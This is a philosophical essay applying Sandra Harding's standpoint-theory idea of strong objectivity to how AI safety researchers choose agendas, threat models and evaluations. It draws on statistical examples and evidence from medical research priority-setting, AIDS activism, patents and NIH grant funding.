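# Strong objectivity as a method for choosing AI safety research questions

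## What strong objectivity is, and what AI safety researchers must choose

Strong objectivity is a standard for research that the American philosopher of science Sandra Harding set out in the early 1990s. It requires researchers to take their questions from the lives of people with little power, and to study themselves and their institutions as critically as they study anything else. Harding meant this to be stricter than the usual ideal of value-free research, which she thought helps researchers detect the values they disagree about but not the ones they all share. She wrote about biology, the social sciences and science policy in poorer countries. Few authors have applied her method by name to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm. But the method is about choosing research questions, and AI safety researchers must decide which dangers deserve work before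 they can test anything.

Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) presented strong objectivity as a consequence of standpoint theory, a family of views about how social position affects what people can know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* attributes three claims to the family: social position shapes knowledge; marginalized groups are better placed than others to notice certain things and ask certain questions; and research, particularly research on power, should therefore begin with their lives.

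### From Hegel's slave to Collins's "outsider within"

The usual history begins with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who described a slave who comes to understand himself as free by struggling against his master and working on the world with his hands. Later readers concluded that the relation between the two is easier to understand from the slave's side. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, and after them the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, applied this idea to class. They argued that the position of wage workers is a better starting point for explaining capitalism than the position of the owners. Lukács called this the standpoint of the proletariat.

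In the 1970s several feminist scholars, working independently, asked whether the same argument held for women and men. One of them, the sociologist Dorothy Smith, recalled in an interview with Carroll (2010), *You Are Here*, that a student had described the trouble of lining up to get into courses and then asked what sociologists had to say about it. Smith kept thinking about the question because the sociology she had learned never dealt with what was happening to people, or with how an organization is actually put together. From Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* she took the rule of starting with actual people and their actual work. The women's movement reached her university in Vancouver at about that time and convinced her that she had been taking part in intellectual life as a male.

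The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock based the argument on the sexual division of labour. In *The Feminist Standpoint*, an essay first published in 1983, Hartsock (2020) argued that women's work as mothers and contributors to subsistence structures their lives differently from men's, and that one could begin to develop a feminist standpoint from this difference, though not complete it.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins added race in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986). She began with Black women who worked as domestic servants in white households, as almost 60 per cent of employed Black women in the United States did in 1940. These women saw their employers at close range and could tell that the employers owed their status to racism rather than intellect or talent, but they also knew that they would never belong to the family. Collins called this position "outsider within",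 and retold an episode from the fieldwork of Judith Rollins, a researcher who worked as a domestic for six months. While Rollins ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as though she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they did not appear to notice.

A position like that is a social location, which people have whether they like it or not. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes this from a standpoint, a critical awareness of how that location affects what one knows, which people have to work for. In an example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from the philosopher Terri Elliot, one visitor to a building sees an entrance, and another, who uses a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. The second visitor sees the stairs because of their social location, and would move towards a standpoint by working out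 with other people why builders keep leaving out the ramp.

### The first demand: where the questions come from

Harding writes that "marginalized lives provide the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". Readers most often overlook the last three words. An example from Smith, which Harding retells, shows what they mean.

Many women spend their days caring for the bodies of children, the old, the sick, men and themselves. They also clean the places where those bodies live and work. This labour frees men in the ruling groups to spend their time on abstract ideas. The better the women do it, the less it looks like work to those men, and the more it looks like part of "nature". Smith's explanation fits some gaps in scholarship that would otherwise seem odd. Sociobiologists called altruism natural in females and unnatural in males, and many Marxists left housework out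 of their accounts of the working class, even though their subject was labour.

Someone who starts from the carers' daily lives will ask why this work falls mainly to women, and how that arrangement affects the economy, the state, the family and the schools. A manager is unlikely to ask this, because to a manager the arrangement does not seem to need explaining. But the carers cannot answer the question just by reporting their experience. The answer depends on employers, legislators and school systems, so Harding tells the researcher to study "the beliefs and activities of people at the center", whose policies shape the lives of people at the margins. Social scientists call this studying up, which means starting from the problems of people who have little power and then investigating the institutions that cause them.

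Strong objectivity mostly concerns the context of discovery, the stage at which researchers pick problems, define their concepts and form hypotheses. Philosophers of science have often treated that stage as a matter of inspiration or taste and applied their rules only to the testing that follows. Harding thought this neglect was absurd. She told Acker in a 2013 interview, *Critical Thinking as an Everyday Practice*, that anyone who thinks about it for two seconds knows that researchers pick topics because they value learning about them.

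### The second demand: researchers as objects of study

Strong objectivity also requires researchers to place the "subject of knowledge", meaning whoever does the knowing, "on the same critical, causal plane as the objects of knowledge". If a sociologist explains voters' opinions by their incomes, schooling and friends, then the sociologist's own opinions, including those about which questions are interesting, need the same kind of explanation. Harding called this strong reflexivity. It requires studying the whole research community and the society whose assumptions that community shares, so a paragraph about the author's own background is not enough.

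Her reason is that beliefs shared by a whole culture serve as evidence at every stage of research without anyone testing them. The stages she lists are selecting problems, forming hypotheses, designing the research (which includes organizing the research community), collecting data, interpreting and sorting it, deciding when to stop, and reporting the results.

Jacobson, in *Women's Perspectives in Research*, gives an example from the middle of that list. Before 1942 the official monthly count of the American labour force missed a great many workers. When the survey's designers changed their procedure, the estimate of employment rose by about a million, mostly people they had previously classed as students or housewives. Roughly a million women recorded as doing their own housework were also doing substantial unpaid work on farms. An ordinary methodologist would say that a better method had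 corrected an error, and would be right. Jacobson objects that the definition of work had not changed, so the women counted as workers once somebody noticed their farm work, but their housework still did not count. That definition came in earlier, at the stage of selecting and defining the problem, and better interviewing could not have changed it.

The two demands depend on each other. Harding held that a maximally critical study of scientists is possible only from the perspective of people whom scientific communities have marginalized, because insiders share the assumptions that need examining. Her own career is an example. In 1989 the Pan-American Health Organization asked her to advise health ministries in Central America. Her hosts in Costa Rica showed her women's construction, legal, health and environment projects, and she noticed, as she told Acker, how far feminist philosophy of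 science was from this work. She and her colleagues in the United States had been discussing physics and chemistry. She changed what she read and, eventually, what she wrote about.

### What the method does not claim

Harding calls marginalized people's lives a necessary but not sufficient starting point for maximizing objectivity. According to Wylie, everyone in the debate agrees that a workable standpoint theory must not assume that a group such as women has a fixed essence or that its members automatically know better, though critics attribute both ideas to it. Oppression can also deprive people of knowledge. Wylie's example is a worker in one of Mexico's export factories who knows intimately how managers squeeze out more output, but may lack the information that would explain why the factory came from West Virginia or why it may leave for Indonesia.

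Researchers do not have to belong to the group whose lives they start from. As Harding points out, Hegel was not a slave, and Marx, Engels and Lukács were not factory workers. She also argues that men cannot excuse themselves from pursuing feminist questions. They too must start from women's lives, which takes listening, reading and critical self-examination. But she wanted women to actively direct the agendas of the movements they belong to, so outsiders who do the research should not run it alone.

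Where a hypothesis came from does not make it pass a test. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, the abstract of a keynote lecture, Harding keeps the conventional duties to be fair to the data and to the severest criticisms. She says the stronger standard is needed when research communities lack diversity and are cut off from democratic movements. One can check whether a given field meets this condition.

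Harding's word "necessary" is still a strong one. Wylie is more careful and treats it as an open question, for each project, which features of a person's position help and with what. For a field as far from Harding's cases as AI safety, Wylie's version is the safer one to carry over. It leaves room for finding that a marginalized starting point improves some kinds of research a great deal and others hardly at all. (Which people count as marginalized is a dispute of its own.)

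### Three choices in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, but they disagree about how much the field covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. The paper contrasts this view with a common tendency among researchers and their organizations to describe the goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as peripheral. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" when nobody is attacking it.

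Harding places the definition of key concepts in the context of discovery, so on her account these definitions are already part of the research. The wide reading is useful to anyone who wants to try her method because it leaves open whose harms are central.

Within the field, three choices come up again and again, and they are the ones to which the method most plainly applies.

Researchers choose which problems to study, and a research agenda states the questions that a field, funder or laboratory considers worth studying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a current example. Its chapter on risk assessment has headings for system evaluations, downstream impacts and loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can correct them. Another chapter covers how to specify,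 build and verify trustworthy systems. Such agendas steer money and careers, but a heading such as "downstream impact assessment" leaves the specific questions open. A team could take them from insurers, ministries or people whose benefits an algorithm has stopped.

AI safety researchers must choose which threats to model. A threat model is an account of what to protect, who or what might attack it, and by what means. A laboratory might write one about a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal the files containing a trained model. Each part of the account requires a decision, and the decision about what to protect is the easiest to make without noticing.

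They also choose which evaluations to build. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people. One might check whether a model can break into a computer network, another whether it deceives its users under pressure, and a third whether people who rely on its advice end up worse off. Threat models and evaluations are both standard tools now. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report 2026, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. The report recommends threat modelling for finding vulnerabilities and capability evaluations for assessing dangerous behaviour, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

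Harding drew up her list of stages for science in general and did not apply it to AI safety herself, but the match is fairly close. Researchers select problems when they set agendas, and their threat models are hypotheses about what could go wrong. A single evaluation covers most of the remaining stages: researchers design the tasks, collect the model's answers, decide which answers count as failures, stop testing at some point and publish a score. A statistician who audits that score can find a miscounted failure, but the audit will not reveal that everyone on the team took the same view of what a failure is.

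## Why ordinary research methods miss assumptions that everyone shares

People in hunter-gatherer societies lived mostly on seeds, berries, greens, roots and small animals, which women gathered and caught. The meat that men brought home was an occasional treat, but anthropologists used to describe men's hunting as the everyday source of food. *Stronger Objectivity for Sciences From Below* (Harding, 2019) points out that most of these accounts came from men who interviewed and observed other men, who often knew little about what women did. A second male anthropologist who checked such an account by also talking only to men would probably have confirmed it.

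Nobody had done anything wrong by the standards of the time. Many of the feminist biologists and social scientists who uncovered cases like this thought they were correcting bad science, and that researchers needed to follow the existing methods more carefully. Harding thinks this explains only part of the problem, because many of the flawed studies already met the standards of their disciplines. Applying those standards more carefully would not have helped.

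### Harding's argument in steps

Her argument runs through several of her writings. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers bring values, interests and assumptions to their work, and some of these affect the results.
2. When different people repeat a study, the assumptions on which they differ tend to show up, because their reports disagree while the thing they are studying stays the same.
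3. If everyone whom the field considers competent to repeat the study holds the same assumption, the reports agree, and the agreement looks like confirmation.
4. The formal rules of method do not help, because they cover testing and leave out the context of discovery.
5. A field that wants to find its shared assumptions reliably, and not by luck, therefore needs critics who have some distance from them.
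6. The best place to look for that distance is in the lives of people whom the prevailing institutions put at a disadvantage.

Harding knows that repeating research is less simple than this. Two teams may disagree because of a dirty test tube or a faulty statistical routine, and laboratories find it very hard to repeat one another's work at all. She also doesn't think anyone can stand wholly outside their own training or period, but in *After Mr. Nowhere* (2015) she says that a small degree of freedom from the dominant framework was enough to begin exposing it.

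Some shared assumptions also do little harm, because everyone shares the interests behind them. Her example is medical research on communicable diseases, which has served most people because a king can catch measles as easily as his slave can.

### What repetition cannot remove

Harding makes this argument without mathematics. The part about repetition can be stated exactly with a basic result from statistics, which she does not use. The example and its numbers are invented.

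Suppose that *n* survey teams each estimate how many hours of leisure the average woman in a town has per week, and that every team counts some housework as leisure. Call the true figure *T*. Team *i* reports

$$x_i = T + b + e_i$$

where *b* is the error that all the teams share and *e*ᵢ is the team's own random error, which is independent of the others, averages zero and has variance *s*². Averaging the reports shrinks the random errors and leaves *b* untouched. The expected squared error of the average is

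$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If the housework adds 3 hours to every estimate and *s* is 10, the expected squared error is 9 + 25 = 34 with 4 teams and 9 + 1 = 10 with 100 teams. Adding more teams never brings it below 9.

The teams cannot discover the 3-hour error by comparing their reports either, because the difference between any two reports is *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, which does not contain *b*. Yet they become more confident as the number of teams grows. If the random errors follow a normal curve, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true figure about 91 per cent of the time with 4 teams, but only about 15 per cent with 100.

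Harding worries at least as much about questions that nobody asks as about wrong answers to the questions people do ask. An unasked question has no estimates that could be biased, so a research agenda can be badly lopsided even though every result in it is sound. She points out that the nationalism of a gun's designers doesn't make it miss, and that the profit motive of a medicine's makers doesn't make it fail. Repeating a trial can confirm that a drug works, but it won't reveal that nobody has tested the alternatives to drugs.

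### Could method be extended to the choice of problems?

A defender of value-free science can accept much of this. Koskinen's survey of the philosophical debate, *Values and Objectivity*, gives what she considers the fairest statement of the value-free ideal. Moral, social and political values may influence which topics researchers choose, how they frame their questions and how the results are used, but not how researchers gather evidence or accept hypotheses. For those tasks, researchers may use epistemic values such as accuracy and simplicity. Harding objects that this ideal lets values shape the research agenda without requiring anyone to examine them.

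One could fix this by extending scientific method to cover the choice of problems as well as the testing, while keeping the old idea of objectivity. Starting from marginalized lives would then be one more technique for getting value-neutral results. Harding calls this the "strong method only" approach and admits it is attractive. She notes that by 1989 even the US National Academy of Sciences counted decisions about which problems to pursue among the methods of science.

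She rejects it for four reasons. First, it implies that results can be value-neutral, as if ideas could be independent of the period that produced them. Second, it makes the beliefs that scientists judge to be true seem to have no social causes, but Harding thinks true beliefs need a causal explanation as much as false ones do. Third, it still treats observers' influence on what they observe as a threat to objectivity, whereas she wants to improve objectivity by studying observers. Finally, she finds it at least odd to send researchers out to reorganize social life, which involves values and politics, in order to get results free of both.

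The last of these is weaker than it looks, because a court also listens to two partisan advocates to reach an impartial verdict, and few people find that paradoxical. The other three are mainly about how to describe research once it is finished. Somebody choosing research questions would do the same thing under either position. Harding comes close to saying so when she grants that a theory of knowledge and a method, broadly understood, may have the same consequences.

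Philosophers of science have moved toward Harding's view on neutrality. According to Koskinen, they have almost unanimously rejected the idea that objectivity means freedom from values. The most written-about argument against that idea concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists must decide how much evidence is enough and whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger, and they cannot do this responsibly without considering what happens to people if they are wrong. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Matthew Brown, would now drop the word "objectivity", but many feminist philosophers, like Harding, think it is too powerful to give up.

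Koskinen proposes that calling something objective means that it is safe to rely on, because someone has effectively reduced an important risk arising from human imperfections as knowers. This fits the leisure surveys, where repetition reduces the risk that one team was careless or unlucky but not the risk that all the teams think of housework in the same way. A result can therefore be objective in one respect and not in another.

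### Which outsiders?

Suppose a second set of 100 teams surveys the same town. These teams treat some visits to friends as unpaid care, so their estimates come out 1 hour too low. The two averages will differ by about 4 hours, with a standard error of about 1.4, and everyone will see that something is wrong.

But they can't tell from the gap what is wrong, because the same gap would appear if the first set were exactly right and the second 4 hours too low, or if the first were 10 hours too high and the second 6. Averaging the two sets doesn't reliably correct the error. If the errors are +3 and −1 hours, the average is off by 1 hour, which is more accurate than the first set but no more accurate than the second. If the errors are 0 and −4, the average is 2 hours too low, even though the first set was correct. And if both sets count housework as leisure, the first is still 3 hours too high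 but the second is now 2 hours too high, so the gap shrinks to about 1 hour, which is too small to stand out from the random errors.

An outside group can therefore show that at least one group is wrong. Harding needs a further argument to show that some starting points are better than others, and she has one. People whom an institution disadvantages did not design it and do not maintain it, so they have less reason to find it natural. Researchers, on the other hand, receive a disproportionate share of the benefits of the social order they are trying to explain. She compares marginalized people to the stranger in classic sociology, who notices things that the locals cannot see. (Critics reply that a theory which denies that anyone has a neutral view has no neutral place from which to rank views, a difficulty known as the bias paradox.)

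The philosopher Helen Longino accepts much of this but avoids the ranking. Her position, which she calls contextual empiricism, holds that data are evidence for a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, the untested beliefs that guide research. Several sets of assumptions are usually defensible, and there is no purely scientific criterion for choosing among them, so individual researchers can't guarantee that their own are free of social values. Longino concludes that objectivity belongs mainly to communities.

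Koskinen lists Longino's four conditions for such a community. It has places where members can publish or voice criticism, and its beliefs change over time in response. Its members share public standards for judging arguments. They also grant each other what Longino calls tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning that they recognize expertise but do not let wealth or social position decide whose views are heard. If the members also disagree about values, somebody is likely to notice an assumption that the rest have missed.

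Harding thinks this kind of diversity is too general. She says research communities do not need to recruit white supremacists to complete the range of opinion, because assumptions like theirs have long influenced research. She also objects that Longino and other philosophers with similar aims do not start from how corporate and government money directs real research.

Longino has less to prove than Harding, since she can welcome critics without first showing that they are in a better position to know. But her conditions give little help to a field that has to fill two committee seats from fifty groups it has never consulted, whereas Harding at least says which groups to consider first.

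Whether Harding is right is partly a factual matter, and the philosopher Cassandra Pinnick, a persistent critic of feminist standpoint theory, has complained that its defenders do not supply the evidence. Harding does cite feminist research in biology and the social sciences, where she thinks projects guided by politics produced less distorted results than supposedly neutral ones. That record is impressive, but it includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many projects that started from marginalized lives failed.

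To answer Pinnick directly, researchers would compare similar teams, some taking their questions from marginalized lives and others from the field's usual agenda. Judges would assess the results without knowing where each team's questions came from. One could run the same comparison within AI safety. The best-known evidence from other sciences comes from less controlled studies, and it combines changes in where the questions come from with changes in who the researchers are, which Harding treats separately.

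### Evidence on changing the starting point

The James Lind Alliance is a British initiative that asks patients, carers and clinicians which questions about treatment are most important to answer. For each condition, it runs an open survey, removes questions that good reviews of the evidence have already answered, and puts the rest to a public vote. Up to 30 questions go to a workshop, where small mixed groups rank them and agree on a top ten.

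Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared these lists with the research that was going on at the time. They took 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, on conditions from asthma to schizophrenia, and found 126 treatments mentioned in them. They then classified the treatments in 1,682 studies that were recruiting in Britain and had been registered between 2003 and 2012. These are the percentages as Crowe and colleagues corrected them in an erratum later that year:

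| Type of treatment | Priorities of patients, carers and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18 | 37 | 86 |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23 | 31 | 11 |
| Everything else, including exercise, psychological therapy, education and social care | 59 | 32 | 3 |

The gap for commercial trials is expected because drug companies have products to test. The gap for non-commercial trials is more interesting because the people who ran them had no product to sell, yet they still tested drugs about twice as often as drugs appeared in the priority lists.

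Crowe and colleagues suggest that some of the patients' questions may never occur to researchers. The chair of a British group for respiratory research said that without the asthma partnership, nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A randomized trial of the exercises followed. Crowe and colleagues also offer another explanation, that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of therapy or social care.

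This is evidence about a change of starting point, and it shows that different people ask for different research. It does not show that the research they ask for turns out better. The comparison is also rough. Crowe and colleagues selected trials by date and country, and not by condition, so some of the gap may reflect which diseases had drug trials under way. The registry holds mostly clinical trials and may miss other kinds of research on non-drug treatments. And some of the voices in the partnerships belonged to clinicians, whom nobody would call marginalized. (I.e. the lists come from the users of research, a broader group than Harding's.)

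A field can apparently broaden its agenda a good deal without starting from marginalized lives. Crowe and colleagues describe an older study of randomized trials that the main non-commercial funders in Britain supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and the trials they funded were mainly of drugs, and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Officials at the health departments more often chose the questions themselves and then invited researchers to answer them. Their trials covered many more types of treatment and a much wider range of health problems. Both kinds of funder presumably drew on much the same pool of researchers, so the difference lay largely in whether researchers or officials set the questions.

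The campaign by AIDS patients and their allies in the United States is closer to what Harding has in mind. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists in the late 1980s challenged the design of drug trials. Researchers wanted clean data, so they excluded people who had taken other medicines or whose test results fell outside a set range. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried a different one. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to stay eligible for a better trial later.

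Someone who started from these patients' lives could see a problem that was hard to see from the trial protocol. People who expected to die without a drug lied to get into trials, and some then secretly took other medicines, so the rules meant to protect the data were making it less reliable. A second hospital that repeated the trial under the same rules would have given its patients the same reasons to cheat. This is very nearly the shared error *b* from the leisure surveys, and it affected the quality of the answers as well as the choice of questions.

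Epstein's account also contains two facts that fit Harding's argument less well. First, the activists took a side in a dispute that specialists were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients to get unambiguous results, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mess of ordinary medical practice. So the assumption was dominant but not universal. Second, the activists' leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. They were marginalized as gay men and as patients, but they had the schooling and confidence to learn virology from scratch. One of them, Mark Harrington, started a list of words he needed to understand that grew into a fifty-page glossary.

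The campaign changed who did the research as well as where its questions came from. In *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* (1993), Harrington recalls that activists first attended a meeting of the government's AIDS trials network in November 1989. They were not warmly welcomed, but after many months of struggle they won votes on every committee. He adds that four years later many of their original criticisms still applied. Because both changes happened together and there was no comparison group, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case fits Longino's account about as well as Harding's, since the activists gained a hearing by mastering the field's shared standards and then using them to argue.

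### Evidence on changing the researchers

The largest body of data is about who does the research. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female inventor teams were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference held over decades and across research areas.

Koning and his colleagues analysed 441,504 patents, as he explains in *Too few women get to invent* in The Conversation. They used an indexing program from the National Library of Medicine to determine whether each patent had a female or male focus, based on its title, abstract and opening text. In 2010, women made up at least half of the team on only 16.2 per cent of patents. The researchers calculate that if men and women had been equally represented over the whole period, there would have been about 6,500 more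 inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 per cent.

*Female Inventors and Inventions*, an earlier working paper by Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019), offers a possible explanation. They argue that people know about and encounter different illnesses, and that these differences affect what they choose to work on. They also warn that adding women to a laboratory need not change what it studies, because junior researchers rarely control their topics. As they expected, the link was stronger when the lead inventor was a woman.

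This evidence concerns only the effect of changing who the researchers are. Nobody measured whether inventors of either sex had started from women's lives in Harding's sense, by studying women's problems and tracing the causes. Women who already wanted to work on women's health may also have been more likely to join all-female teams, so the topic may partly explain who was on the team. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that a field's agenda is independent of its membership. It supports the part of the argument that Harding and Longino share, but does not favor either of their positions over the other.

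Grant funding shows how a topic can receive less money even when reviewers treat it fairly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. According to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, Donna Ginther and colleagues found that the NIH funded 29.3 per cent of new applications led by white scientists between 2000 and 2006, and 17.1 per cent of those led by Black scientists. In 2019 Travis Hoppe and colleagues reported that the choice of topic explained more than 20 per cent of the gap. *Steps towards equity in research* reports that Black applicants more often proposed work on subjects such as community and population health, which had lower award rates. Hoppe and colleagues wondered whether reviewers were biased against such topics.

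*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the same data, sorting 96,697 first-time applications from 2011 to 2015 into 148 topics. Black scientists led 1,643 of the applications, and half of those were on just 15 topics. Reviewers chose 47 per cent of all applications on those 15 topics for full discussion, compared with 46 per cent on the other topics, and gave both groups nearly the same scores.

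The difference arose later. The NIH consists of separate institutes, each with its own budget and priorities, and the 15 topics tended to go to institutes that could fund a smaller share of the applications they received. Once Lauer and colleagues allowed for each institute's award rate, the topic no longer detectably affected an application's chances. The applicant's race still did, and allowing for award rates reduced the racial gap by only 14 per cent.

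Lauer and colleagues all worked for the NIH, and Lauer had also co-written the 2019 paper, so the NIH was studying itself, though with data that outsiders can check. Their result answers the charge against the reviewers but shifts the question to the institutes' budgets, which peer review does not cover. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5 per cent of these first-time applications, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them came from Black scientists. The National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities received about 15 per cent of its applications from Black scientists and funded 6.2 per cent of the total. A reviewer could score every proposal correctly without ever having to ask why one institute could fund a much larger share of its applications than the other.

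This is indirect evidence for Harding's method. It links researchers' race to their topics, and those topics to institutes with less money per application, but nobody assigned researchers a starting point or measured what the unfunded projects would have found.

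## Deciding whose lives to start from

Harding tells researchers to start from all the lives that a society marginalizes, and adds that no single life is the ideal starting point. A team with limited time and money has to be more selective. It needs a reason to start from, say, loan applicants rejected by an automated system rather than the staff who handle their complaints. Philosophers have doubted whether standpoint theory can provide such a reason.

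### The bias paradox

Standpoint theory claims that all knowledge comes from some social position, and that views from unprivileged positions tend to be less partial and less distorted. In *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), the philosopher Kristina Rolin points out that the second claim seems to require an impartial standard for comparing views, while the first seems to rule one out. The term "bias paradox" comes from Louise Antony, who used it in 1993. A later paper, *The bias paradox*, describes the difficulty as a choice between objectivism and relativism. Feminists who give up on impartiality still want to say that women's oppression is real, not just that it looks real from women's social position.

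Suppose a team decides that defendants understand a court's risk-scoring software better than judges do. If the team reaches this conclusion from its own social position, a judge can dismiss it as one more partial opinion. If the team claims to have no position, it abandons standpoint theory, which was its reason for starting from the defendants' lives.

Harding thinks some claims are simply false, such as the old theory that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they take mathematics courses. She also thinks some starting points are better than others, partly because of their record: "Democracy-advancing values have systematically generated less partial and distorted beliefs than others." In an endnote, however, she admits that her account makes scientists sound as if they stood outside history and could work out which positions in it are best. She says they can't, which is why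 they must also study themselves.

The appeal to democracy has two gaps. First, somebody has to say which values advance democracy, and Harding distrusts the usual answers. A physicist asked her whether she wanted national physics projects run by fifty-two people, one picked at random from each state. She prefers real dialogue, and suggests starting from John Dewey's proposal that people who will bear the consequences of a decision should have a proportionate share in making it. Second, Dewey's proposal is about who gets a say, which doesn't depend on who understands the decision best. A patient, for example, has the right to refuse an operation even if the surgeon understands it better.

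The other gap is that calling a belief "distorted" requires a standard, and if the standard comes from democratic movements, their record will automatically look good. Rolin's answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, is that people in any inquiry take some claims for granted until someone gives them a reason for doubt. Those defaults come from a particular time and place, but the participants can still use them to judge between two views. In the AIDS trials, for example, researchers and activists both wanted to know what a drug did to people who took it as directed, and by that shared standard the patients had noticed a real flaw in the protocol.

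Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, also argues that standpoint theories do not contradict themselves, which seems right for limited comparisons. A team can say that people in one position will notice more about a stated question than people in another, by standards that both groups accept. Harding usually claims no more than this, since she writes of better grounds for "certain kinds of knowledge". The paradox remains when the two groups share no standard, for instance when they disagree about what counts as a harm. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, a later handbook chapter, describes the remaining task as criticizing harmful biases while accepting that others help.

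A research team's choice of whose lives to start from is a hypothesis. The team can write down what it expects those people to notice, and what result would show that it chose badly.

### A model in which somebody knows the truth

In a computer simulation the programmer knows the right answer, so nobody needs a neutral judge. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used simulations to ask whether a group could learn more simply because a more powerful group ignores it. The basic version works like this:

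1. Each agent must choose between two options, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and the agents don't know which. In fact it is better.
2. Each agent begins with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
3. In every round, agents who are more than 50 per cent confident try B. The rest try A, which teaches them nothing about B.
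4. Everyone shares their results. Marginalized agents learn from all of them, and dominant agents learn only from those of their own group.
5. The rounds continue until nobody's choice is likely to change.

Agents revise their confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose that B succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and that an agent is 70 per cent confident in the higher figure. If she tries B once and it works, her confidence becomes

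$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.78$$

If B had failed three times in a row, her confidence would have fallen to about 41 per cent and she would have switched to A. From then on, only other people's trials of B could change her mind.

Wu ran each setting 10,000 times, with between 3 and 18 agents. The marginalized group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. The difference in accuracy follows almost directly from the set-up, because whenever the dominant group settles on B, the marginalized group sees the same evidence and settles on B too, but it can also be right when the dominant group is wrong.

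The marginalized group usually found the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone. When all agents share everything, an unlucky early run of results from B can lead them all to abandon it. Dominant agents who ignore part of the evidence react more slowly, so some of them keep trying B, and the marginalized agents learn from those trials. The community as a whole, however, did worse than one in which everyone listened.

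These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the marginalized group receives the dominant group's evidence. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman notes that Wu's model does not apply to people who are shut out of education and never see that evidence. Harding had set a similar condition for standpoint theory itself, that some marginalized people must be able to observe what people at the centre do. The results also assume that the dominant group ignores the marginalized group's evidence completely. When Wu let the dominant group discount that evidence instead, both groups reached the right answer equally often, though the marginalized group still reached it sooner.

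The agents also all face the same question, with two options that the programmer chose. No agent can propose a third option or ask why the choice is between these two. So the model supports a claim about who gets better answers, not Harding's main claim, which is about who asks better questions.

Powerful people can have this advantage too. Wu points out that industrial scientists who read academic research but withhold their own occupy the same place in the network as the marginalized group. An AI company that reads every published safety paper but keeps its own test results private would also have the advantage, while the people its system scores, who see none of those results, would lack it.

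### Survey the group, or work with its critics?

Wu's marginalized agents know more without struggling for anything or understanding why others ignore them. Most standpoint theorists would say these agents have a useful social location but no standpoint, because they think people must work for a standpoint through political or intellectual struggle, usually together. Philosophers call this the achievement thesis. Tilton observes in *Woke Excuses for Ignorance* (2024) that claiming marginalized people automatically know better does not explain how social position and knowledge are connected.

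The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright wants to drop the thesis. He worries that academics will decide in advance what a properly enlightened member of the group would think, and then count only the members who agree with them. *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), inspired by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, defends a view Bright calls naive. On this view, an oppressed group's standpoint on questions that matter to it is whatever would win a majority vote among its affected members, and other people should defer to that standpoint under conditions that real cases of oppression often meet.

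Part of his case rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter's chance is 40 per cent, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 is almost always wrong.

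Independence matters as much as *p* does. A group might hear a false rumour about one question in five, so that only 20 per cent of members get those questions right, while 70 per cent get the others right. The average member is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is now wrong on one question in five, however many people vote. The leisure surveys had the same kind of shared error.

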